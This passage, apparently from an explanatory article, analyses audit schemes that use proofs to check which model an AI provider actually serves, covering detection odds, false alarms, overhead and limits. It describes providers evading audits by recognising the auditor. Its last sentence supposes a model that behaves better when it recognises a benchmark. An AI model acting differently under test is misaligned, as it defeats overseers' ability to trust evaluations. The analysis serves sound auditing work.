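Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and a proof has a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer. Each audited request then reveals the cheating with probability 0.001, so by the 3/ε rule the auditor needs about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching it. If a proof has a 42% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, 70 proofs are enough. The number of proofs needed doesn't depend on how many customers the service has.

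Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 per request, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand honest requests, none of which raised an alarm. Those requests alone only show that the rate is below roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, an honest provider would get as many flags as the dishonest one in the example.

An honest provider has little extra work to do. Recording and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but few requests need one. The prototype made its proofs inside a protected area of a processor, so the auditor has to trust the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this because they rely on cryptography alone, but they would take much more computation.

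The provider has to cooperate by changing its serving software, keeping the records for a time and answering every demand for proof. The scheme also assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor before step 3. A provider that can will be able to run the committed model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else, and every proof will still be valid.

Even a perfect proof shows only which model produced an answer. When the weights are secret, the commitment ties the provider to one model, but that model may have been a cheap substitute from the start. A hidden system prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the proof has to cover the provider's instructions too. A model that cheats less when it recognises a benchmark would pass every check, because the same weights produce its behaviour in the test and in use.
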